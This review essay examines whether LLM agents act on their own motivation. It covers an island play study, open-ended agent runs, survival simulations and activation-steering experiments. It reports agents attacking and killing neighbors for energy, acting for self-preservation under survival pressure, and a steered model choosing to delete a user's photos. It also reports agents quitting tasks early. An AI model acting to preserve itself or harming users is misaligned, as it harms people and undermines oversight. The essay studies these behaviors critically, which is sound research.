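In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT put Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in control of a figure on a simulated island with flat-topped hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, received the position of every object as text and could make the figure walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

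Thirteen agents each spent thirty hours on a separate copy of the island. Every hour, the program put the objects back where they had started and cleared the agent's conversation. It kept the agent's files, which included a diary of events and a list of what the agent had learned.

The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out pictures on the ground and set up cubes as bowling pins. One accidentally threw its ring into the sea and built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. Another set out to put a cube on top of each of the eleven hills in one session. A third recorded fifty rounds of juggling, then noticed that all fifty had taken 2.4 seconds, less than the roughly 2.6 seconds a single throw takes to come down. It had been grabbing most of the cubes again before they left its reach, so it canceled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

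Some of the activity looked like research. One agent suspected that a cube goes higher when thrown during a jump, so it compared throws from the air with throws from the ground at the same settings. It then tried throwing on the way down, which should have made the cube go less high, and the cube did go less high.

All thirteen agents started from the same position but soon diverged. Agent 12 wrote down that jumping was useless for climbing, which was false, and never set foot on a hill. It spent most of its time on pictures, including a clock, a butterfly and a sailboat.

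Cloos and colleagues call this behavior play because it shows four signs from the literature on human and animal play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the agent pursues for their own sake and readily changes. They leave open whether the agents enjoy it.

### Testing what the agents had learned

Cloos and colleagues then gave the thirteen agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with thirteen agents that had never seen the island.

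| Goal | After thirty hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire, the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

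The model's parameters were the same in both groups, so the advantage had to come from the agents' notes. To check this, the researchers erased specific notes from three agents and ran each task five times with and without them. One agent had noted that throwing the rock hard produces extra cubes. Without that note, it built an average of two towers instead of six. A second agent had wrongly noted that it should stack cubes by throwing them, and it built taller towers without that note. A third took 19 minutes to get a block onto the Spire without its note about throwing in mid-jump, and one minute with it.

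An AI coding assistant had made throwing in mid-jump work when it wrote the simulation's code. The researchers hadn't known this, so they could hardly have steered the agents toward discovering it.

These tests measure learning, not initiative. Agents given thirty hours of assigned practice might have learned just as much, but Cloos and colleagues didn't include such a group. The tests do show that the notes were more than a story about exploring. They also make the agents' choices look more like what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call authentic autonomy, which depends on an agent's individual experience. Agent 12, for example, drew pictures for most of its thirty hours partly because of a mistake it had made.

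### The message that kept them going

The thirty hours of activity on the island were thirty one-hour sessions, and the program started each one by sending the word "Begin". Claude Code often ended its turn after a while, as an assistant does when it has finished a job. The program then replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Even with this message, the agents in early trials became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly resets partly to prevent this. Agent 12's habit of drawing one picture an hour matches the resets, which cleared the ground.

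Agents with a task can also stop early. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research agents that finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again. The study also cites a leaderboard with a special note on GPT-5.5, because somebody had to prompt the model to continue each time it stopped early.

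The island agents could choose to do nothing, but unlike a resting person, they still had to reply to each prompt. After building a spiral galaxy out of cubes, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the edge of it, and then answered each "Please don't stop" prompt with a single dot. Cloos and colleagues label such periods "resting" because the agents often described them as a break. The dots fit Franceschelli and Musolesi's point that an agent built on a language model can't refuse to respond.

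However, the loop and the message weren't enough to produce this variety. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten mostly small or older models a folder of invented public-service records, such as a city's pending budget proposals. A loop called each model for up to fifty turns, with open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want."

The models opened the records in 96.9% of the 1,800 open-ended runs, but 80.3% of runs reached the limit without the model writing a file. Many models read the same files over and over. When the prompt asked for a short summary, 86.0% of runs produced something, so the models were able to write. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the model stated that it needed an instruction. The program gave it no way to ask anyone, so some of the apparent idleness may have come from being unable to ask.

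Behavior varied more between models than between prompts. Gemma 3 12B never produced a document or set itself a task, while Apertus 8B did one or the other in 90% of its runs. About half of Apertus 8B's runs, however, contained only boilerplate. All ten models had the same loop, so the loop can't explain the differences between them.

### Taking away the curious personality

In the main island runs, the agents also had a file called SOUL.md that described their character and included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." This description never changed, so it worked like the fixed emotions in Humanoid Agents. It was not a drive, because the program stored no level of boredom that rose during a dull hour and fell after a new game.

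Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file. They also cut the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each session, leaving only the location of the agent's files and how to reach the island. After thirty hours, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

This is strong evidence that an agent doesn't need explicit drives to take up varied activities that nobody assigned, since these five agents had no needs, no task and no description of themselves as curious. It is weaker evidence that describing agents as curious had no effect. The comparison checked only whether each agent had ever recorded each of twenty activities and techniques, so bowling once counted the same as bowling every day. A less curious agent could have rested twice as long without changing the result, and five runs are too few to reveal a small difference.

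Besides the loop, the shorter setup kept the "Please don't stop" message and the agents' two memory files, which came with instructions. The instructions in one file were to record techniques, separate tested facts from hypotheses, and note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. These instructions, which the model reads every hour, are a likely source of its experiments but a much less likely source of the bowling or the butterflies. Giving the agents blank files would show how much the instructions contributed.

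A prompt can matter more with a weaker model. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to set its own tasks. It explored its folder only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. When it chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognizing square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in training data.

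Their agent also tended to set itself the same task again if it had forgotten to record finishing it. The variety on the island may have depended on records in a similar way. At the start of a session, agent 12 looked through its list of earlier pictures and chose a shape that wasn't on it. It moved on from the butterfly because its notes showed it had already made one, whereas Alice in D2A moves on from breakfast because her hunger score has changed.

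### Training as a source of activity

When an agent has no drive, task or personality file, much of what still shapes its behavior comes from the model's training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes two stages of this training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Post-training then usually trains only the replies of one character, the Assistant. Either stage could give a model habits that show when nobody tells it what to do.

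Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, looked for such habits by giving sixteen models minimal prompts, such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark, without the formatting that normally marks a chat. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time. Meta's Llama models wrote literary text more often than anything else. Alibaba's Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect comes from exam data in the models' training. Each family tended toward its own subjects even though the models had no loop, memory or world.

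When Kwon and Zou put similar prompts into the usual chat format, the models often asked what the user wanted. Kwon and Zou attribute this to post-training, which teaches models to work out what a user intends. So training can also teach a model to wait for instructions, and the models that asked for instructions in Kozachek and Srivastava's study may have learned this the same way.

More capable models seem less inclined to wait. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, told twenty models they had free time and gave them a terminal, web access and a way to end the session. The more capable models took more of their ten turns and used the tools more, while weaker ones often got confused and quit early. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

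Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that training objectives don't explain many of the preferences they found. For instance, models choosing between a shorter and a longer version of a job picked the shorter one more often if the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically. Companies would have little reason to want that, since users often hand over tedious work. But training can produce preferences that nobody intended. Models could have picked this one up from human writing, which is full of complaints about boring jobs. The researchers had no versions of the models from before post-training, so they couldn't check where the preferences came from.

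The island study also suggests that what agents do depends on the model. Cloos and colleagues ran agents on two other Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, for ten hours. They had another Claude model score every episode for each of the four signs of play, then added up the scores. Over the first ten hours, Opus 4.7's total for each sign was about five times Haiku's. An agent could get a higher total by playing more often or more elaborately, but either would be a difference between models running in the same software.

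Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had a much narrower range of activities than the Opus agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a picture on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files. All ten still had the file that described them as curious and easily bored, while the Opus agents' range had hardly changed without it. Part of the difference could come from the software, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi ran in their own companies' coding assistants.

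Cloos and colleagues argue that their agents can't just have been replaying memorized examples, because the island was new and the agents learned facts about it. They are right about the facts, but the argument doesn't cover the activities, since bowling, constellations and heart-shaped memorials are all familiar human pastimes. Opus 4.7 may have learned from human writing what people do with blocks and free time, or Anthropic may have trained it to be curious, or both. Running the same model on the island at several stages of its training would help separate these explanations.

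### How the three views would read these runs

People who think built-in drives make an agent self-motivated could deny that the island agents qualify, because those agents have no need levels that fall over time. They would then have to explain why Alice, who cooks eggs because a number has changed, is more self-motivated than an agent that invents a juggling challenge and cancels its own record. They could instead count dispositions from training as motivations, as Luck and d'Inverno's broad definition allows. This seems the better choice, but it means an agent can be self-motivated without a hunger score. The agent's notes and surroundings would also have to explain why it builds a heart in one hour and goes bowling in another.

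The island is a harder case for critics who trace an agent's purposes to its designer. The MIT researchers wanted activity, and they made the rock produce cubes to see whether the agents would find out, but they set no standard that bowling or drawing butterflies would satisfy. The designers of Humanoid Agents, by contrast, chose how quickly their characters got bored. A critic could instead trace the agents' purposes to Anthropic. If the company trained the model to be curious, the agents' exploring may serve Anthropic's purpose. If the curiosity is an unintended by-product of training, the purpose has no identifiable owner under the rule that it belongs to whoever set the standard. Froese and Ziemke's objection still applies, because nothing on the island affected whether the agent continued to exist, and even the lost ring was back at the next reset.

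These runs also support the view that observers supply the initiative. Unlike the silent triangles in Heider and Simmel's film, the island agents described their actions in English, so a reader has a story of motives before interpreting anything. Readers of such stories can disagree widely. Szeider had all six models rate every run on a ten-point scale of conscious experience, and the ratings for some runs ranged from 1 to 9. GPT-5 rated its own runs 1.0 on average, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same runs 7.3. These are ratings of experience, not initiative, but both judgments depend on how a reader interprets the same text.

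Anyone can count the towers, though, so they don't depend on an observer's interpretation. Dennett's test also favors the agents in some episodes. Someone who assumed the juggling agent wanted a genuine record could have predicted that it would cancel a false one. Knowing only that the program was about to send "Please don't stop" would have let them predict that the agent would reply, but not what it would do.

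## Simulations in which an unmet need ends the agent

Characters in Humanoid Agents come to no harm if they never eat. In other simulations, the program removes an agent whose energy runs out. If drives depend on having something to lose, they should be easiest to see there.

### Energy and death on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a simulation on a 30-by-30 grid, based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move one square, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce. It gains 50 by stepping onto a food square. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and the program removes it. Agents can also give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take their energy. The prompt lists these rules but does not tell agents to stay alive.

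Agents on their own foraged well, but their success depended on how the program described the grid. All the models gathered two to three times as much energy when the program listed coordinates as when it drew a map in text characters. The need for food was the same in both cases, so the amount an agent gathers partly measures how well the model reads its surroundings.

When food was plentiful, agents running GPT-4o-mini, the only model in this test, reproduced without being told to. Most did so soon after reaching 150 units, and reproducing left them with almost nothing. This looks more like a drive to have offspring than a drive to stay alive, or it may just be what a model does when its prompt includes the option to reproduce.

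Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed put would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbor would give it up to 20 more. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure within 20 steps. The route was either safe or led through poison, and they warned the agent in the prompt that stepping on the poison meant dying soon.

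| Model | Attacked its neighbor | Shared energy | Went for the treasure, safe route | Went for the treasure, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
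| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

The percentages fit six trials per model, so 83% is five trials and 17% is one.

A general drive to survive should appear in both tests, but only GPT-4o clearly put its own survival first in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbor half the time in one test but walked into the poison every time in the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away while starving, yet mostly refused to enter the poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials, although Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

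Refusing the poison is also ambiguous. Even the agents that always went for the treasure got only about half as far on the poisoned route, presumably because the poison killed them. An agent that cared only about the treasure would also have reason to hesitate, since it couldn't collect the treasure if it died on the way. A better test would let the agent reach the treasure first and die afterwards.

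### A drive or a familiar story

The prompt contains no instruction to survive, but much of its wording would suit a survival story. In it, agents "die" and can "attack and kill" each other. Each agent's status lists its parent, descendants and age in "steps survived", and the agent is asked for its thoughts and feelings. One agent announced, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." A model could produce that line because it is pursuing survival, or because it has learned how people talk in stories about starvation.

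Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behavior to human writing, which they say is full of survival-oriented reasoning. Both explanations therefore attribute the behavior to training but differ on what the model learned. If it learned to pursue survival, it should do whatever the rules require, however strange, and the wording should affect its behavior less than if it learned how such scenes usually go.

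Two controls would help separate these explanations. In the first, energy becomes "the counter", and an agent whose counter reaches zero "leaves the grid". In the second, the program removes agents whose energy gets too high rather than too low, so food becomes dangerous. A model following the usual story would probably keep collecting food, at least at first, while one trying to stay on the grid would avoid it. A capable model might pass the second test by reasoning about the rules alone, so it would also help to describe the same situation in the third person and ask the model what the agent will do next. If its answers matched the agents' choices, there would be little reason to think the model was doing more than predicting a character.

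Masumori and Ikegami ran none of these. Besides the safe route, they ran two controls on wording. In preliminary trials, they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and reported similar behavior without giving figures. The word "die" apparently stayed in the prompt. For the other control, they added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. With that sentence, GPT-4o attacked in one trial out of six, down from five, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in three. The results table shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash went from attacking in three trials to none, but the discussion describes the opposite.

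The paper interprets the fall in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that they reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. But the energy rules and the risk of removal hadn't changed. A model that writes one kind of scene for a starving agent and another for a game player would produce the same result. With six trials in each condition, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

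Another useful control is to remove the threat to the agents' survival. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) does this in a game where four agents running the same model share a battery, and tests whether they still behave unethically. Even in the hardest scenario, all four survive if each takes an equal share of 2.5 units, so an agent that takes more can't be doing so because one of them has to die.

### When the prompt asks for survival

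In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), agents pay for every token, or piece of text, that they generate. They earn energy by answering exam questions, which the simulation calls jobs. An agent that reaches zero shuts down, and only a donation from another agent can revive it. The cost of generating text is

energy = 0.015 × tokens × √(model size in billions of parameters)

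so 4,000 tokens cost a model of size 4 about 120 units and a model of size 9 about 180. Five agents, running models of sizes 4 to 9, played for 30 rounds.

In the prompt, survival is the agents' primary motivation, so their efforts to stay active can't show that a survival drive emerged by itself. Hansen and colleagues use the word "survival" only as an analogy. Their experiment can still show how strongly a threat of shutdown influences agents compared with other instructions.

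The agents' behavior also depended heavily on whether they were told to maximize their own energy, as in half the runs, or the group's total, as in the other half. In the standard setup, no agent told to maximize its own energy ever donated. When the goal was the group's total, one agent spent 29% of its actions on donations, mostly to revive the two largest models, and it shut down at least once in two of the five runs. It never shut down when told to maximize its own energy. The rule about running out of energy and the instruction to survive were the same in all runs.

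Hansen and colleagues also changed one feature of the simulation at a time:

- Without the extra charge for model size, no agent shut down and none donated.
- Without a discussion before each round, agents chose the same job more often, and hard jobs fell from 38% to 20% of attempts in the competitive runs.
- Without memory of earlier rounds, hard jobs rose to 57% of attempts in those runs.
- With half as many jobs, the three smallest models still survived every competitive run.
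- When agents could cheaply sabotage a job, only one ever did, four times in all.

In the competitive runs, the two largest models evidently didn't write less when the first change made writing more dangerous. The largest spent 451 units a round with the size charge and 153 without it, but both figures work out at about 10,000 tokens. The second-largest generated between 7,600 and 7,800 tokens a round either way. Both models shut down in every competitive run with the charge, so writing less would have helped them, though they may have had little control over how long they reasoned.

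### Populations that have to reproduce

In *TerraLingua* (2026), each agent starts with 50 units of energy and loses one every step. It dies when its energy runs out, or after 100 steps however well it eats. Agents can have offspring and leave written notes that others find and edit. In the main version, each agent is told that it is "an autonomous living being" with no set goal, and that surviving is one of the things it might choose to do.

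The study compares eight conditions, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps each. These are the average lengths of time before a population died out or a run ended, for six of them:

| Condition | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Main version | 1,671 |
| Rules only, with no suggested goals | 1,590 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 |
| Agents can't read existing notes | 2,251 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 |
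| Agents see the last 20 steps, and food is plentiful | 419 |

The other two conditions removed the agents' personalities and charged energy for writing notes.

Removing the list of suggested goals hardly affected how long populations lasted, so agents didn't need the word "survive" in that list to keep a population going. But the rules-only prompt still describes the agent as a living being and lists the ways it can die. It also includes a personality score for fertility, which the study defines as the strength of the agent's reproductive drive. Agents live at most 100 steps, so a population needs at least seventeen successive lifetimes to last 1,671 steps. How long a population lasts therefore depends heavily on reproduction, which the prompt encourages in most conditions.

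When the instructions encouraged creativity, the agents almost stopped reproducing, and their populations lasted little longer than a single lifetime. They wrote more notes than in any other condition and neglected foraging. As in the Energy Society, changing a few sentences of instruction had a large effect even though the rules about death stayed the same.

Hunger doesn't explain the aggression very well either, because groups fought and defended territory most often when food was plentiful. Those agents also saw a longer history, but populations that saw an equally long history and had scarce food lasted longer than those with plentiful food. A model labeled the agents' logs, and its labels showed more cooperation than conflict in every condition. *TerraLingua* attributes this partly to companies training models to be helpful.

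### What removal costs the model

When one GPT-4o agent kills its neighbor on the grid, the same model generates the behavior of both. After the death, it continues to generate the survivor's behavior with the same parameters. The program removes the dead agent's name, energy level and memory, which held only the last three steps.

If the agent is the character together with its records, and not the model alone, then removing it does end something. But a donation brings a stopped agent back in the Energy Society, and a programmer could restore a dead agent on the grid from a saved copy. A designer can also switch off the rules that cause these deaths, so the deaths don't answer Froese and Ziemke's objection that a machine, unlike a cell, doesn't have to keep working to exist.

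In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents internet access and a monthly budget for calls to the model, and counted an empty budget as death. One agent initially woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily money on waking and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and wrote a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

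Such an agent stops when its budget runs out, though the model remains available to everyone else. Masumori and colleagues had removed or reversed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation, so the project can't show that a wish to continue arose spontaneously. They call the project a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. They also repaired failures and changed the software during the run.

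An agent's death could affect the underlying model if the developer trained the model on the simulation's results, since training changes its parameters. An agent that lost reward by dying might learn to avoid death even in situations unlike those in any story it was trained on. None of these simulations included such training.

### A state inside the model

All the needs described so far reach the model as text. A prompt can include "your energy is 3", and the model may treat that as urgent, as part of a game or as irrelevant. Researchers can also change what happens inside the model without changing the text.

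As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, compared the activations for sentences about pain with those for control sentences about fear, anger, harmless sensations and neutral events. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, which they then cleaned of unrelated variation:

pain direction = average for pain sentences − average for control sentences

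Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for pain and (1, 1) for the controls. The pain direction would be the difference, (2, 0). Steering adds this direction to an activation, so (1, 4) becomes (3, 4). Removing the direction from (3, 4) gives (0, 4).

They found such a direction in all 25 models they tested. When they steered the models during neutral sentences about drawers and forms, the models began to write about being trapped, worthless or a failure, although nothing in the prompt mentioned distress.

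After fine-tuning models to stop answering every question about their states with a denial, the researchers had them choose between two buttons. In 5% of trials without steering, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 chose to delete its own weights rather than press a button that did nothing. With steering toward pain, it chose deletion in 75% of trials. The rate was 21% with random directions of the same strength, 9% with fear and 58% with sadness. The model also became far more likely to choose to delete the user's photos.

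The steered model's choice to delete itself is nothing like a drive to survive, nor is it an attempt to escape pain. When one button offered relief with no downside and the other did nothing, steering reduced the choice of relief from 86% to 56%. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts, so its choices don't show that it preferred harm. The effect also needed a narrow range of steering strength. At half the strength, the model chose to delete itself in only 15% of trials.

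Hostile words alone didn't have this effect. Tagliabue and colleagues offered the model the button that deleted the photos in 140 conversations where a user insulted, dismissed or misled it. Such conversations activate the pain direction, but without steering, the model never chose the harmful button in 560 trials.

They learned much less from removing the direction than from adding it. When they removed it from all 25 models and gave the models hostile conversations, 24 responded much as before. The exception, a small Gemma model, sometimes treated the insults as jokes. But the models had shown little distress to begin with, so there was little for the removal to reduce. The result shows only that these replies didn't depend on the direction, which may still play a part in ordinary behavior.

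Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated text from internal state more cleanly. Each model first wrote about two imaginary zones without any steering. It then reread the same text while the researchers steered it toward a good or bad state during the passages about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. The words were identical in every condition, and only the intermediate results saved from the reading differed. Five of the seven models still leaned toward the zone paired with the good state and away from the one paired with the bad state.

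When given a tool to do so, one of those models, OLMo-2-32B, also removed an imposed negative state more often than it removed random changes. It didn't use the tool to give itself a positive state. Tagliabue and colleagues used the same procedure on this model with their pain direction and found no such relief-seeking, so evidence for one kind of bad state evidently doesn't carry over to another.

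It is also unclear whose state these directions represent. The pain direction responded to mistreatment about equally whether the model was playing a nurse, a talking dog or a teapot, so it may represent the situation of whoever speaks next. It responded much more weakly when the prompt presented the exchange as dialogue in a book. Berg and Kaiser found that their effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit to the zone. This suggests that the model had recorded the zone as bad, not that it remembered feeling bad there.

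Directions like these may also influence behavior under threat. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behavior under survival pressure to a direction for self-preservation as a character trait, and reports that changing this direction can adjust the behavior.

A simulation could use steering to test the survival story more directly. The program would leave energy out of the prompt and steer the model toward an unpleasant state more strongly as energy fell. If the agent learned to look for food, it couldn't be responding to words about hunger, because the prompt would contain none. The designer would still have chosen the state and its strength. Steering might also lead the model to play a character who is suffering, as Tagliabue and colleagues warn about their own results. The agent would then still be acting out a story, even though nobody had written one into the prompt.
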